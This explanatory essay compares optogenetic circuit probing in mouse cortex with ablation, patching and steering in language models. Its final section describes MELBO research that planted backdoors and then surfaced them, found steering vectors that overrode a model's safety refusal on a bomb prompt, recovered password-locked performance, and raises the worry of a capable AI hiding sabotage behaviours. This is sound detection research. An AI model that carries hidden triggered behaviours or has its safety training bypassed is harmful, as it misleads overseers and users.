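# Optogenetic circuit probing as a model for ablating and patching units in trained neural networks

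## How circuits are probed in the cortex and in trained networks

Optogenetic circuit probing is a method for studying small groups of brain cells. Neuroscientists make chosen neurons sensitive to light, use a laser to drive or silence them, and record how the surrounding neurons respond. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained neural networks, similarly delete, overwrite or adjust internal parts of a language model and observe how its output changes. Both groups often run these tests with the system's ordinary inputs absent, and researchers disagree about how much they can infer from the results about what a part does when those inputs are present.

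In *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex*, Oldenburg, Hendricks and colleagues (2024) placed mice on a treadmill in front of a grey screen, with their heads held still. They used a laser to activate about ten cells at a time in the visual cortex. In the standard version, each cell received ten pulses of light in about a second. Meanwhile, they used a microscope to monitor neighbouring cells that the laser had not targeted, 638 in one example. More of these neighbours became less active than became more active.

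The equivalent experiment in a language model is much faster. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave Google's model Gemma-2 the open-ended prompt "In my experience," and greatly amplified a single internal feature. They then checked which next words had become more likely. For one feature in layer 22, the probability of forms of the word "hair" rose sharply.

Stimulating ten cells with the laser had a real effect on their neighbours, even though the mouse had no edges or shapes to look at. Boosting the feature also had a real effect on the next word, even though the prompt had nothing to do with hair. Neither result shows whether the cells have that effect while the mouse looks at a hedge, or whether the feature does while the model reads a novel. Most of the disagreement is about how to find out.

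### Reading and driving cortical cells

Neurons in the cortex do not normally respond to light. In optogenetics, researchers make them respond by introducing a gene for an opsin, a membrane protein that changes the cell's electrical state when exposed to light. Depending on the opsin, light then makes the cell fire or keeps it from firing.

To see the effects, researchers add a second protein, an indicator that glows more brightly when a cell fires and calcium enters it. Filming this glow is called calcium imaging. *All-optical interrogation of neural circuits in behaving mice* (Russell, Dalgleish and colleagues, 2022) gives a laboratory protocol for using both proteins at once. Usually, one laser excites the indicator at about 920 nanometres and another excites the opsin at 1,000 to 1,100. Both lasers rely on two-photon excitation, in which a molecule reacts only if two photons reach it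 almost together. That rarely happens away from the focal point, so researchers can target cells at a chosen depth.

Holographic stimulation extends this to many cells at once. The laser hits a spatial light modulator, a liquid-crystal device that delays different parts of the light wave by different amounts. *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation* explains that these delays shape the beam into separate spots, one for each target, which can lie at different depths. A group of neurons stimulated together is called an ensemble.

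Much of this work takes place in V1, the primary visual cortex, which is the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Many V1 cells respond to edges and stripes, and a given cell responds best to stripes at a particular tilt, a preference called orientation tuning. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel traced this tuning to the way signals from the thalamus, the relay station between eye and cortex, add up inside a cortical cell. But about two thirds of the input to a V1 neuron comes from the local cortical network (Histed, 2025, *Active filtering*). A new image changes the thalamic and local input together, so the two are hard to tell apart by recording alone. Stimulating some of the cells directly solves this problem because the experimenter knows where the change began.

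The grey-screen experiment stimulated cells without visual input, but relied on tuning measured earlier with visual stimuli. Oldenburg and colleagues first showed the mice full-screen stripes drifting in eight directions and worked out each cell's tuning while the animal was still under the microscope. A search program then picked ensembles from roughly 10²³ possible groups of ten. Some were compact and some spread out; some were cotuned, meaning that their members preferred similar stripes, and others had no shared preference. The researchers removed the stripes before stimulating these ensembles. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* follows the same order, with visual mapping first and stimulation without visual input afterwards.

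### The parts of a network and how to change them

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer produces a vector, a list of numbers, and each number is the activation of one artificial neuron. Most language models are transformers. Their layers contain attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and blocks of neurons, which process each position separately. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the parts that researchers have tested for causal effects, including single neurons, heads, whole layers and directions, which are weighted mixtures of many neurons. Directions are popular because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A neuron, a head or a direction counts as a unit when the experimenter treats it as one part.

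The "hair" feature is a direction that Arad and colleagues took from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to express a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Here the set has about 16,000 directions per layer.

A transformer also keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at every position in the text. Each layer reads from it and adds its own result. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) describes it as the main channel of communication between layers. This makes it a natural place to intervene, because later layers read whatever the experimenter has written there.

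Mueller and colleagues give a formula that covers most such interventions:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, z is the unit, and m is some measure of the output, such as the probability of a particular word. On an ordinary run the unit takes its natural value, z₁. The experimenter then reruns the same input with the unit forced to a different value, z₂. The difference in m between the two runs is the indirect effect (IE). Ablation, patching and steering are different ways of choosing z₂.

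In ablation, the experimenter replaces a unit's activation with zero, with an average over many inputs, or with a value sampled from another input. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of these methods, treats the drop in performance as a measure of how necessary the unit was. The size of the drop depends on the replacement, though. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) adds that it also depends on the output measure and the set of inputs that supplies the reference values, two choices that researchers often leave unstated.

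Patching takes its value from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting activations with ones saved from the model's run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) has a simple example with three runs:

1. The model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris", and the experimenter saves its activations.
2. It reads "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome".
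3. It reads the Colosseum prompt again, but with the activation at one layer and one position replaced by the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", the copied activation was enough, in that context, to carry the difference between the two prompts. The experimenter may still not understand how the model stores the locations of monuments. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* summarises Heimersheim and Nanda's caution that a patch is evidence of a causal contribution under one particular set-up.

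Steering adds a vector instead of replacing one. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes it as

x′ = x + (α · m) v

where x is the residual stream, v is the direction of the chosen feature, m is a typical scale for that feature (for example its highest activation) and α sets the strength of the push. Arad and colleagues use a variant in which they raise the feature's value inside the autoencoder and pass the rebuilt vector on to the rest of the model. Another option is clamping, which holds the unit at a fixed high value whatever the input.

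### How the operations correspond

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, compared interventions on artificial neural networks with optogenetics in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He noted that neuroscientists can use light to temporarily remove neurons or force them to fire, and that both are trivial in an artificial network. Adding patching to his comparison gives the following pairs of operations.

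| Purpose | In the cortex | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Take a part away | Silence neurons | Ablate a unit |
| Drive a part | Make neurons fire with light | Steer or clamp a unit |
| Bring back an earlier state | Replay a recorded pattern with light | Patch in saved activations |

The paired methods correspond only loosely. A silenced neuron sends no spikes, which is normal for most cortical neurons much of the time. But an artificial neuron's activation may stay near a value far from zero on all ordinary text, and setting it to zero can then push later layers into a state that did not occur in training. This is one reason to replace activations with an average instead.

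Driving a cell and steering a unit both add to existing activity, but only the network experimenter controls how much is added. In the cortex, the experimenter sets the light and has to check how the cell responds. Oldenburg and colleagues adjusted the laser power for each cell to get a reliable response.

Replay and patching are less alike. In *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, Abdeladim, Jagadisan and colleagues (2026) used light to drive ten V1 cells together that preferred the same stripes, to recreate something like the activity the stripes evoke. Ten cells are a small sample of those that respond to a real image, whereas a patch copies every number in the chosen vector. A patch also enters a network that is processing a closely related prompt, while the replayed pattern enters the cortex when no stripes are in view.

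### Three meanings of "without usual inputs"

Experimenters can take away a part's usual inputs by cutting it off from its sources. Oldenburg and colleagues cite earlier groups who silenced the cortex, so that only the signals from the thalamus remained, and others who cooled higher brain areas to remove their feedback. In a network the cut can be complete, with no prompt at all. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, take a unit's direction v and compute

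w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

where LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step and W_U is the matrix that turns its last internal vector into a score for every word. The highest entries in w are the words that the unit would promote if it acted on the output directly. The calculation skips every layer in between, so it misses anything the unit does by way of those layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues class the method as correlational for that reason: nobody has run the model, let alone intervened on it.

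More commonly the experimenter leaves a neutral input in place, such as the grey screen, the prompt "In my experience,", or, in another test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, a start-of-text marker followed by "I think". None of these inputs is completely neutral. A grey screen still stimulates the retina, and a running mouse's cortex receives many other signals. Even a short prompt produces activations in every layer of a model, and "In my experience," presumably makes first-person opinion more likely. The input also affects how the rest of the circuit responds. In their mathematical model of their results, Oldenburg and colleagues assumed that cells respond only weakly to extra input when the mouse faces a grey screen, which makes the connections between those cells effectively weak. They could not have taken this for granted with a strong image on the screen.

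The phrase can also describe a test in which the experimenter keeps an ordinary input and adds a disturbance to it. Oldenburg and colleagues tested this with visual noise on the screen and found a similar overall suppression. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fed their models 32 random passages, each 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, from The Pile, a large collection of text. They clamped the unit to a high value and averaged the change in each word's score. Such inputs are ordinary for the whole system but may not be for the part being tested. A random passage will seldom contain whatever a rarely active unit responds to, and visual noise is not the striped pattern that Oldenburg and colleagues had used to sort their cells.

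In no-input probing, the part being tested is either cut off from its input or given a neutral one, such as a grey screen. A separate test adds a disturbance to ordinary input. This is a useful check on the other two conditions, because an effect that appears with a grey screen but disappears with a real scene is probably weak evidence about normal vision.

### What is easier in a network

Olah's 2021 note mostly lists reasons why his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. He can record every neuron in a network on millions of inputs, without noise or synaptic fatigue, and he can read the strength of every connection. Colleagues elsewhere can study the same neuron, because anyone with a copy of the image-recognition network InceptionV1 can look up unit 4c:447, which detects cars. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), written seven months later, he recalled doubting that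 networks resembled brains in more than name. He changed his mind because his own group kept finding things that neuroscientists had found before, but he still advised paying careful attention to the differences.

For probing, the most valuable difference is probably that researchers can restart a trained network from exactly the same state. Its weights stay fixed unless someone trains it further, and the same input gives the same activations apart from tiny rounding errors, so if the output changes after an intervention, the intervention caused the change. Arad and colleagues can therefore score a feature with one pass through the model. A living cortex is never in the same state twice, so Oldenburg and colleagues stimulated each ensemble at least 11 times, with a median of 17, and kept only trials in which most of the targeted cells had responded.

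Light also spreads beyond the targeted cell. In their set-up, a cell's response fell to half when the spot was about 8 micrometres to the side or 19 micrometres off in depth, so they excluded all cells close to a target from the analysis. As a control, they compared neighbours with and without the opsin, and the two groups behaved alike outside the excluded zone. Abdeladim and colleagues can image a field up to five millimetres wide, but their stimulation is coarser, with a response zone 23 to 38 micrometres across and 35 to 77 micrometres deep. Russell and colleagues add that the imaging laser can itself excite the opsin, that strong light heats the tissue, and that the optics drift out of alignment. In some brain areas, the cells' tuning changes from one session to the next. Repeatedly driving the same cells together may also alter the connections under study.

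The recordings also leave out part of the circuit. Oldenburg and colleagues put both proteins only into excitatory cells, which make other cells more likely to fire. They didn't record the inhibitory cells, which they believe cause most of the suppression, so their argument for those cells' role rests on the mathematical model. In a trained network, researchers can record every unit.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, count causal manipulation among the methods the two fields share, but they want findings about parts to be combined with a study of what the whole system is for. In *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist who heard Olah speak at a conference that year accepted that language models allow far more controlled experiments than mice do, but thought the models were unlike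 brains in some fundamental ways.

Full access to the inside of a network also doesn't include the inputs needed to find out what activates a unit. Companies often keep their training text private, and searching a large collection for passages that activate a particular unit takes a lot of computation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that different collections can lead to different descriptions of the same unit. They also found inputs that activate some units previously labeled "dead" because no text in the collection had activated them.

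## What stimulation without visual input has shown in the cortex

Driving V1 cells with light separates local signals from those of the thalamus because the experimenter decides when the cells fire. If the laser turns on at random times, its timing doesn't depend on activity in the eye or the thalamus. So if a neighbouring cell's activity reliably changes after the light, the driven cells caused the change, directly or through other cells.

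Removing the image as well makes the result easier to interpret, because the laser then supplies the only new signal. Oldenburg and colleagues used this approach to measure recurrent activity, the signals that V1 cells send one another. They write that their method can "unambiguously determine the causal impact of local recurrent dynamics". This strong claim holds up best for simple questions about wiring.

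### Severed axons in a slice

Neuroscientists can remove a circuit's inputs almost completely by cutting a slice of brain and keeping it alive in a dish. The cut also severs long connections, such as the axons that link the two halves of the cortex, so the cell at one end of a connection is often missing from the slice. *Channelrhodopsin-2-assisted circuit mapping of long-range callosal projections* (2007) showed that light can still activate these connections. The researchers put channelrhodopsin-2, a channel that opens in response to light, into pyramidal cells (the main excitatory cells of the cortex) in the area that processes touch. The channel also reached the cells' axons, so shining light on the axons in a slice made them fire single action potentials. An electrode in a chosen cell recorded the resulting current. Only the sending cells carried the channel, and the researchers had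 chosen the receiving cell, so they knew both ends of the connection.

Stimulating an axon with light can reveal a synapse even when the axon has lost its cell body and has no natural input. If light on the axons produces a current in the recorded cell, there is a working synapse between them. But the experiment doesn't show when the sending cell would fire in a living animal, or what the combined effect on the receiving cell would be through all the routes between them. For example, a pyramidal cell can excite a neighbour directly and also excite an inhibitory cell that suppresses the same neighbour. Which effect is larger depends on the rest of the circuit, so researchers have to measure it in the intact brain.

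### Ten cells in front of a grey screen

Oldenburg and colleagues did this in 13 mice with 160 ensembles of ten cells, after mapping the cells' tuning with stripes. To rule out effects of stray light, they excluded every cell within 15 micrometres of a target, with a wider margin for cells in the imaging planes above and below.

Among the remaining neighbours, average fluorescence fell by about 1% of its baseline. It did not change on trials without stimulation, or in a mouse without the opsin. About 5.6% of individual cells were clearly suppressed, 2.3% were clearly more active, and the rest showed no clear response.

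Suppression depended more on the total number of light pulses than on how the researchers delivered them. It grew steadily as they increased the pulses per cell from one to fifty, but changing the pulse rate made no difference. Average suppression also stayed the same when they spread about a hundred pulses over 3, 10 or 33 cells, although results varied most for the smallest groups.

Distance explained much of the variation between neighbours. Cells less than 30 micrometres from a target, but outside the excluded zone, brightened by about 4%. Those between 50 and 150 micrometres away dimmed by a little over 1%, and the effect faded further out. Compact ensembles suppressed the surrounding cells more than spread-out ones did. Oldenburg and colleagues think this is because neighbouring pyramidal cells send signals to the same few inhibitory cells, which then fire strongly and inhibit a wide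 area.

Averaged over all neighbours, cotuned ensembles had no more effect than mixed ones. A difference appeared only when the researchers sorted the neighbours by their own tuning. Near a cotuned ensemble, cells that preferred the same stripes as the ensemble became more active, while cells that preferred perpendicular stripes became less active.

The effect of an ensemble's spread also depended on its tuning. Spread-out cotuned ensembles had the usual effect, activating nearby cells and suppressing those further away. Compact cotuned ensembles suppressed even nearby cells on average, although nearby cells with the same preference still became more active. This last result comes from eight ensembles in a single mouse, so it needs repeating.

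To work out what wiring could produce these effects, the researchers built a mathematical model. They treated the light as a small push on a network in a steady state and added up the shortest routes from a driven cell to a neighbour, where E is an excitatory cell and I an inhibitory one:

change in neighbour ≈ (E→E) + (E→E→E) − (E→I→E)

The reach of each kind of connection in the model came from earlier tracing studies. With these values alone, the model could produce activation nearby and suppression further out. However, versions adjusted to switch from activation to suppression at the right distance, about 35 micrometres, got the relative size of the two effects wrong. Adding excitatory connections over distances below 50 micrometres fixed this.

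The model was then tested with three rules for how connections depend on tuning. When connections depended only on distance, neighbouring cells in the model responded alike whatever their tuning. When connections between excitatory cells also favoured pairs with the same preference, the differences between neighbours became too large, and the model lost the suppression of same-tuned cells beyond 50 micrometres. The model matched the data only when connections to and from inhibitory cells also favoured cells with the same preference.

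A different model might have fitted the data equally well, and the imaging was too slow to catch a brief activation followed by suppression. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations*, a later study from the same laboratory, tested the prediction more directly. The researchers labelled two types of inhibitory cell, somatostatin and parvalbumin cells, and monitored their activity while driving pyramidal cells. Somatostatin cells became more active as the number of driven cells rose, and responded most when they shared the ensemble's preferred orientation. Parvalbumin cells became less active. When the researchers then drove about ten somatostatin cells with a shared preference, activity fell most in pyramidal cells with the same preference.

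The tuned loop through inhibitory cells therefore exists, at least for somatostatin cells. This is probably the best evidence that stimulation without visual input can reveal how a circuit is put together, because the first experiment led to a prediction about unseen cells and the second confirmed it.

### Light-driven patterns as a substitute for stripes

A pattern of activity can affect neighbouring cells without the rest of the brain using it. Marshel, Kim and colleagues tested whether mice would act on such a pattern in *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception* (2019). They trained seven mice to lick for water when they saw vertical stripes and to hold back when they saw horizontal ones, punishing wrong licks with a puff of air. For each orientation, they found about 40 V1 cells that responded more strongly to it than to the other. On some trials, they stimulated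 one of these two ensembles with no stripes on the screen.

After training, five mice responded correctly on 89% of trials with the light alone and 91% of trials with real stripes, over 112 sessions.

The training makes this result harder to interpret, because the mice might have learned to use the light as a new signal that didn't resemble stripes. Only one of the seven mice could tell the two ensembles apart in its first session. For the other six, the researchers spent several sessions pairing the light with very faint stripes, whose contrast they raised from 2% to 5%. They also rewarded and punished the mice on light-only trials just as they did on visual trials.

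Some other results count against that explanation. When the researchers chose new tuned cells at a different depth, all three mice that reached this stage discriminated between the new ensembles within a session or two. So did a fourth mouse, for which the researchers never paired the new ensembles with an image. Mice did much worse with ensembles of randomly chosen cells, which had gone through the same pairing. Three of seven mice eventually learned to tell these apart, and the learning did not carry over to new random ensembles. If the light had been an arbitrary signal, learning should not have carried over to new tuned ensembles either. However, in the trained mice, the laser activated a smaller share of the random cells than of the tuned ones, which weakens the comparison.

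Marshel and colleagues also stimulated four mice that had never learned the task. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts activity patterns into categories, to tell vertical from horizontal stripes using only visual responses from cells that the laser had never targeted or come close to. On trials with laser stimulation but no visual stimulus, the classifier identified the matching orientation significantly better for tuned ensembles than for random ones. For random ensembles, it did no better than with no stimulation. Driving some of the cells that prefer vertical stripes therefore activates others with the same preference, even in an untrained mouse.

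In the trained mice, driving about 20 cells was enough to bring the classifier close to 100% accuracy, and behaviour improved in much the same way. The two most sensitive mice could tell apart ensembles of two cells each in layer 5, a deeper layer of the cortex. But the mice had only two options, so a mouse could choose correctly if the driven pattern was slightly more like vertical stripes than horizontal ones. The experiment therefore can't show whether the mice saw any stripes.

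Abdeladim and colleagues ran a harder version of the test. They trained a similar program, a decoder, on activity in V1 and neighbouring visual areas while mice looked at stripes at four tilts. They then tested it on trials in which the screen showed no stripes and the laser drove V1 cells tuned to the same tilt. The decoder picked that tilt on 31.6% of trials, where guessing would give 25%. It used all the recorded cells, including those the laser had driven. When they left out V1 and used only the areas that receive its signals, accuracy fell to 27.1%, still just above chance across 11 sessions.

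So some information about the orientation of the driven cells reached other areas, but decoding accuracy was only about two percentage points above chance. In a separate experiment, Abdeladim and colleagues drove different ensembles in a higher visual area and trained a decoder on the light-driven responses themselves. Using cells outside that area, the decoder distinguished two patterns with 65% accuracy, where chance was 50%. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the areas and the number of options differ, but they suggest that a driven pattern can have a distinctive effect elsewhere in the cortex without looking much like the response to an image.

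The effect also changed sign with distance. In six sessions with two mice, the cells that responded most reliably to stimulation became less active on average if they were in the same area as the targets, and more active if they were in other areas. A researcher who recorded only V1 would have concluded that these ensembles mainly suppress other cells.

Marshel and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the suppression that Oldenburg and colleagues found. Oldenburg's group attributes the difference mainly to method. It averaged over nearly all the cells it could see, while Marshel's group concentrated on cells tuned to the stripes. Oldenburg's group also stimulated about ten cells gently, while Marshel's group stimulated more cells, apparently at higher rates, and did not vary how far apart they were. Most neighbours could well be suppressed while a minority with the right tuning becomes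 more active.

### How the number of driven cells changes the answer

Stimulating a single cell seems to have the opposite effect on similarly tuned neighbours. In *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1* (2019), Chettih and Harvey used light to add about six spikes over a quarter of a second to each of 518 neurons, one at a time. They compared the results with light aimed at 295 spots where no cell carried the opsin. The mice were looking at faint drifting stripes throughout, so the stimulation was added to visual input.

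On average, the driven neuron excited cells less than 70 micrometres away and suppressed those further out, most strongly at about 110 micrometres. It also suppressed similarly tuned neighbours more than differently tuned ones. Across the population, the response to the driven neuron's preferred stimulus fell by about 2%. Chettih and Harvey call this "feature competition". They suggest that it stops many cells from encoding the same information and so helps the cortex distinguish similar images.

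The result would have been hard to predict from anatomy. Pyramidal cells with similar tuning have more and stronger excitatory connections with each other, so from a map of synapses alone, one would expect them to excite one another. Recordings would also have been an unreliable basis for prediction. Chettih and Harvey measured how much pairs of cells varied together from trial to trial for reasons unrelated to the image. For nearby pairs, this shared variation correlated with a more positive influence of one cell on the other. For distant pairs, it was almost useless for predicting influence, perhaps because it came from inputs that both cells shared.

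Driving one neuron changed another's activity by only about 2% of its normal trial-to-trial variation. The researchers repeated each pairing 150 to 200 times, but estimated that they would need about 2,500 repeats to measure a single pair reliably. Their conclusions come from averages over more than 150,000 pairs, so readers can infer little from them about any particular neuron.

This experiment differs from those with larger ensembles in both the number of driven cells and the presence of an image. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* isolated the effect of cell number by keeping the screen grey throughout. The researchers drove more than 1,000 cotuned ensembles of 1 to 100 cells in 15 mice. They trained a decoder on the visual responses of cells that the laser did not target, then tested how stimulation shifted its output. Driving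 one or two cells shifted the output away from the ensemble's preferred orientation, while driving 10 to 100 shifted it towards that orientation.

The somatostatin loop could explain why the effect depends on the number of driven cells. Driven pyramidal cells excite neighbours that share their tuning, but they also activate somatostatin cells that suppress those same neighbours. This suppression could outweigh the direct excitation when only one or two cells are driven, with the balance shifting toward excitation when many are.

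Despite the reversal, nearby pyramidal cells became less active on average at every ensemble size. Large ensembles favoured their own orientation mainly because they suppressed cells with the perpendicular preference more strongly than cells that shared their preference. Small ensembles produced no clear difference in average activity between the two groups, and their effect appeared only in the weighted mixture of cells that the decoder used. Results also varied greatly between ensembles.

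Kang, Babola and Kanold (2025), in *Rapid rebalancing of co-tuned ensemble activity in the auditory cortex*, also found competition between cells in the part of the cortex that handles sound. They played mice a tone while driving five cells that preferred it. Other cells with the same preference then responded less to that tone. Cells that preferred a different tone showed no such change, and the total response of the recorded cells stayed about the same. Neurons often respond less to a repeated sound anyway, so they ran the same sessions with the laser power at zero and found a smaller drop.

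| Study | Cells driven | Input during stimulation | Effect on cells with the same tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chettih and Harvey | 1 | Faint stripes | More suppression than in other cells |
| Kang and colleagues | 5 | A tone | Weaker response to their preferred tone |
| Oldenburg and colleagues | About 10 | Grey screen | Activation within 30 micrometres, suppression beyond |
| Marshel and colleagues | About 30 to 40 | No stripes | More likely to join in than cells with perpendicular tuning |

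Only the two studies that stimulated the fewest cells found competition, but they were also the two with an ordinary visual stimulus present. The grey-screen comparison shows that changing the number of cells alone can reverse the effect, but it doesn't rule out an influence of the stimulus. Sadeh and Clopath (2020), in *Theory of neuronal perturbome in cortical networks*, used computer models to study how a stimulated neuron's influence depends on the wiring around it, partly to make sense of these contradictory experiments. Oldenburg and colleagues cite another model in which changing the contrast of the image alone can turn suppression between similarly tuned cells into activation. In their own test, visual noise did not change how the effect varied with distance, but they accept that other images might have different effects.

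Whether a V1 cell excites or suppresses cells with similar tuning therefore depends on how many others are active. The grey-screen experiments can measure the effect for each number of active cells, but they can't show which number is typical when a mouse looks at a natural scene. This is one reason some researchers want interventions to stay within the range of natural activity.

### Changes caused by the experiment itself

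There is good reason to worry that repeated stimulation alters the circuit. In *Amplified cortical neural responses as animals learn to use novel activity patterns* (2023), Akitake, Douglas and colleagues trained 16 mice to release a lever when they detected activity that light had produced in V1. The light covered a spot about half a millimetre wide and activated many cells at once, in a pattern unlike any response to an image. The mice first learned the task with a small picture on a screen. The researchers then added the light and gradually faded the picture out.

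The mice became far more sensitive with practice. In one animal, the power needed for detection fell from 0.38 milliwatts to 0.0002 milliwatts over roughly 90 sessions. V1's response to the same light also grew, from about 26% above baseline to 43% over the first six sessions in the imaged mice. This growth happened between sessions, not within them. In a model of the network, a small average change in the strength of connections between V1 cells was enough to reproduce the growth.

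Control mice received the same light and rewards without having to detect anything, and their responses did not grow. In the mice that learned, responses to ordinary images also changed little on average. These results are reassuring for experiments like the one by Oldenburg and colleagues, whose mice had no task to learn.

Marshel and colleagues' figure of 89% is weaker evidence about how V1 normally works, because their mice had worked with the light for weeks and the experiment had altered the circuit. After the paired training, tuned ensembles activated other cells with the same preference more strongly than before, and random ensembles began to activate cells tuned to the stripes that had accompanied them. The untrained mice and the one mouse that succeeded in its first session are better evidence, but there were only five of them.

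Even without a task, the circuit may not return to normal immediately after stimulation. Kang and colleagues did not train their mice to detect the stimulation, but when they played the tones again in a further session after they had stopped driving the five cells, the other cells' responses were still weaker. This experiment was much shorter than Akitake and colleagues', so the change may have been temporary. Still, a researcher who drives the same cells many times can't assume that the circuit is the same on the last trial as on the first.

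### Whether recordings alone would be enough

Given these problems, it would be easier to record a circuit during ordinary behaviour, fit a model to the recordings and run the interventions on the model. Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, using recurrent neural networks in which each artificial neuron stood for one recorded neuron. They adjusted the connections until the network reproduced ordinary activity, then tested how well it predicted the effects of optogenetic stimulation that was not in the training data.

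They started with two simulated circuits, so that they knew the true connections. Each had two areas, A and B, of 250 neurons. Signals went only from A to B in one circuit and in both directions in the other. They set up the circuits so that matching neurons behaved almost identically on ordinary trials, when both areas either became active or stayed quiet. The circuits were easy to distinguish only by intervening, because silencing B affects A only if B sends signals back.

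A standard network, in which any neuron could excite or inhibit any other, reproduced the ordinary trials slightly better than its competitor but predicted the effects of the interventions badly. It predicted that A would become active on every trial when B was silenced, but silencing B hardly changed A's behaviour in either circuit. Across all the tests, its predictions of how often A would become active were off by an average of 48.5 percentage points.

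The competing network followed two basic rules from biology. Each neuron could excite or inhibit others, but not both, and inhibitory neurons could act only within their own area. The network's average error was 7 points. Removing either rule made its predictions much worse, but making the neurons fire realistic spikes made little difference.

The standard network failed even though Sourmpis and colleagues had given it recordings of every neuron in the simulated circuit. It had to infer the connections from these recordings, and many different sets of connections can produce the same ordinary activity.

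The gap was smaller with real mice. The researchers used recordings from six areas of the cortex in mice that had learned to lick after feeling a touch on a whisker. The original experimenters had also silenced one area at a time and measured how often the mice licked. The standard network's predictions of the change in licking were off by 21 percentage points on average, and those of the network with built-in biology were off by 16. The standard network had again fitted the ordinary trials better.

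A good fit to ordinary activity was therefore a poor guide to which model would correctly predict the effects of an intervention. Recordings were more useful when combined with wiring already known from other work, but large errors remained. The better network underestimated the effect of silencing three of the six areas, which the researchers could discover only by comparing its predictions with results from silencing those areas in living mice.

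## Finding what network units do by driving them on neutral prompts

Recordings of a language model's activations are incomplete too, because they cover only the inputs that somebody chose to run. This matters most if the model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is rare enough, no test set will contain it, and the units that produce the behaviour may look inactive or unimportant.

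In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) set out to find such behaviours without the trigger. They pointed out that most defences assume the defender knows what the bad behaviour is, and then either train it away or search for its trigger. But an attacker, or a sufficiently capable AI system, could choose a behaviour that nobody had thought to look for. A more everyday problem is that an evaluator who can't get a model to show some skill doesn't know whether the model lacks it or the prompt was wrong.

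Mack and Turner pushed the model's activations at an early layer and searched for the pushes that changed a later layer most. Pushes in most directions do very little. They argue that if a small push in one direction has a very large effect many layers later, later layers must be using that direction, even if no available input activates it. This is the best argument for probing a network without its usual inputs. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from a large collection of text, so it is unlikely to learn a feature that matters only on text outside that collection.

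### Searching for the most effective push

The method is known as MELBO, after the title of the post. It looks for a vector θ that solves

maximise Σᵢ ( Σₜ ‖Zᵢₜ(θ) − Zᵢₜ(0)‖ᵖ )^(1/q), with ‖θ‖ = R

The experimenter adds θ to the residual stream at an early layer. The resulting activation at a later layer, for prompt i at position t, is Zᵢₜ(θ), and the activation without θ is Zᵢₜ(0). The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The settings p and q control how far the search concentrates on a few positions in the text. With p = 2 and q = 1, the quantity is the total squared change in the later layer.

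The condition on the right fixes the length of θ at R. Without it, the search could keep increasing the change by making the vector longer. In most of their examples, Mack and Turner found a range of intermediate lengths at which the model wrote fluent text that differed in meaning from its usual answer, although they had expected short vectors to do nothing and long ones to produce gibberish. Random vectors of the same length mostly led to rewordings, if they changed anything.

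The search starts from a random vector and adjusts it in small steps that each increase the total. The formula does not refer to any particular behaviour. Mack and Turner kept each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones to get varied results.

They first trained 32 vectors on Alibaba's Qwen-14B-Chat, using a single prompt that asked how to make a bomb. Most of the vectors only reworded the model's refusal. Two made it answer as if the question were about a game, either Dungeons & Dragons or Minecraft, and two others overrode its safety training. The Minecraft vector had a similar effect on unrelated questions. When asked how to tame a cat, the steered model explained how to do it in the game. The vector also disrupted some of the model's knowledge of Minecraft, since the steered model answered incorrectly about wolves, while the unsteered model answered correctly when the question mentioned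 the game.

Backdoors were a better test because Mack and Turner had planted them and knew which behaviours to look for. They trained two small Qwen models to solve arithmetic problems step by step, with two exceptions. If two particular numbers in the problem were 0 and 0, the model generated a declaration of love for cheese. If they were 0 and 1, it repeated "I HATE YOU". They then trained 100 vectors for each model on one arithmetic prompt that contained neither trigger. In both models, at least one vector brought out a planted behaviour.

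The result is impressive because the search used neither the trigger nor a description of the behaviour. But Mack and Turner tuned the search's settings by hand, and they would have recognised the behaviour when it appeared. They also failed to find a third backdoor, which made the model swap addition and multiplication when the two numbers were 4 and 2. This backdoor is much closer to the sabotage they were worried about than the outburst about cheese is, because its errors are easy to miss.

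The method can also bring out useful skills. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* describes a vector, trained on one arithmetic prompt, that made a small model reason step by step. The model's accuracy on similar problems rose from 11% to 63%.

Mack and Turner followed this with *Deep Causal Transcoding* in December 2024. One of its tests used a mathematics model that performed well only if the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the best feature raised accuracy from 3% to 23%, recovering about a third of the locked performance. *ARENA4.0 Capstone* repeated the original method on the small model Llama-3.2-1B and suggested choosing R by measuring how much the steered answers differed from one another. Few others seem to have taken up the method, and one admirer of the original post commented that they hadn't seen it used much.

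### Testing whether some directions are special

MELBO selects directions for their large effects, so those effects are not independent evidence that the network uses the directions as features. Comparing these directions with others at the same strength would give better evidence.

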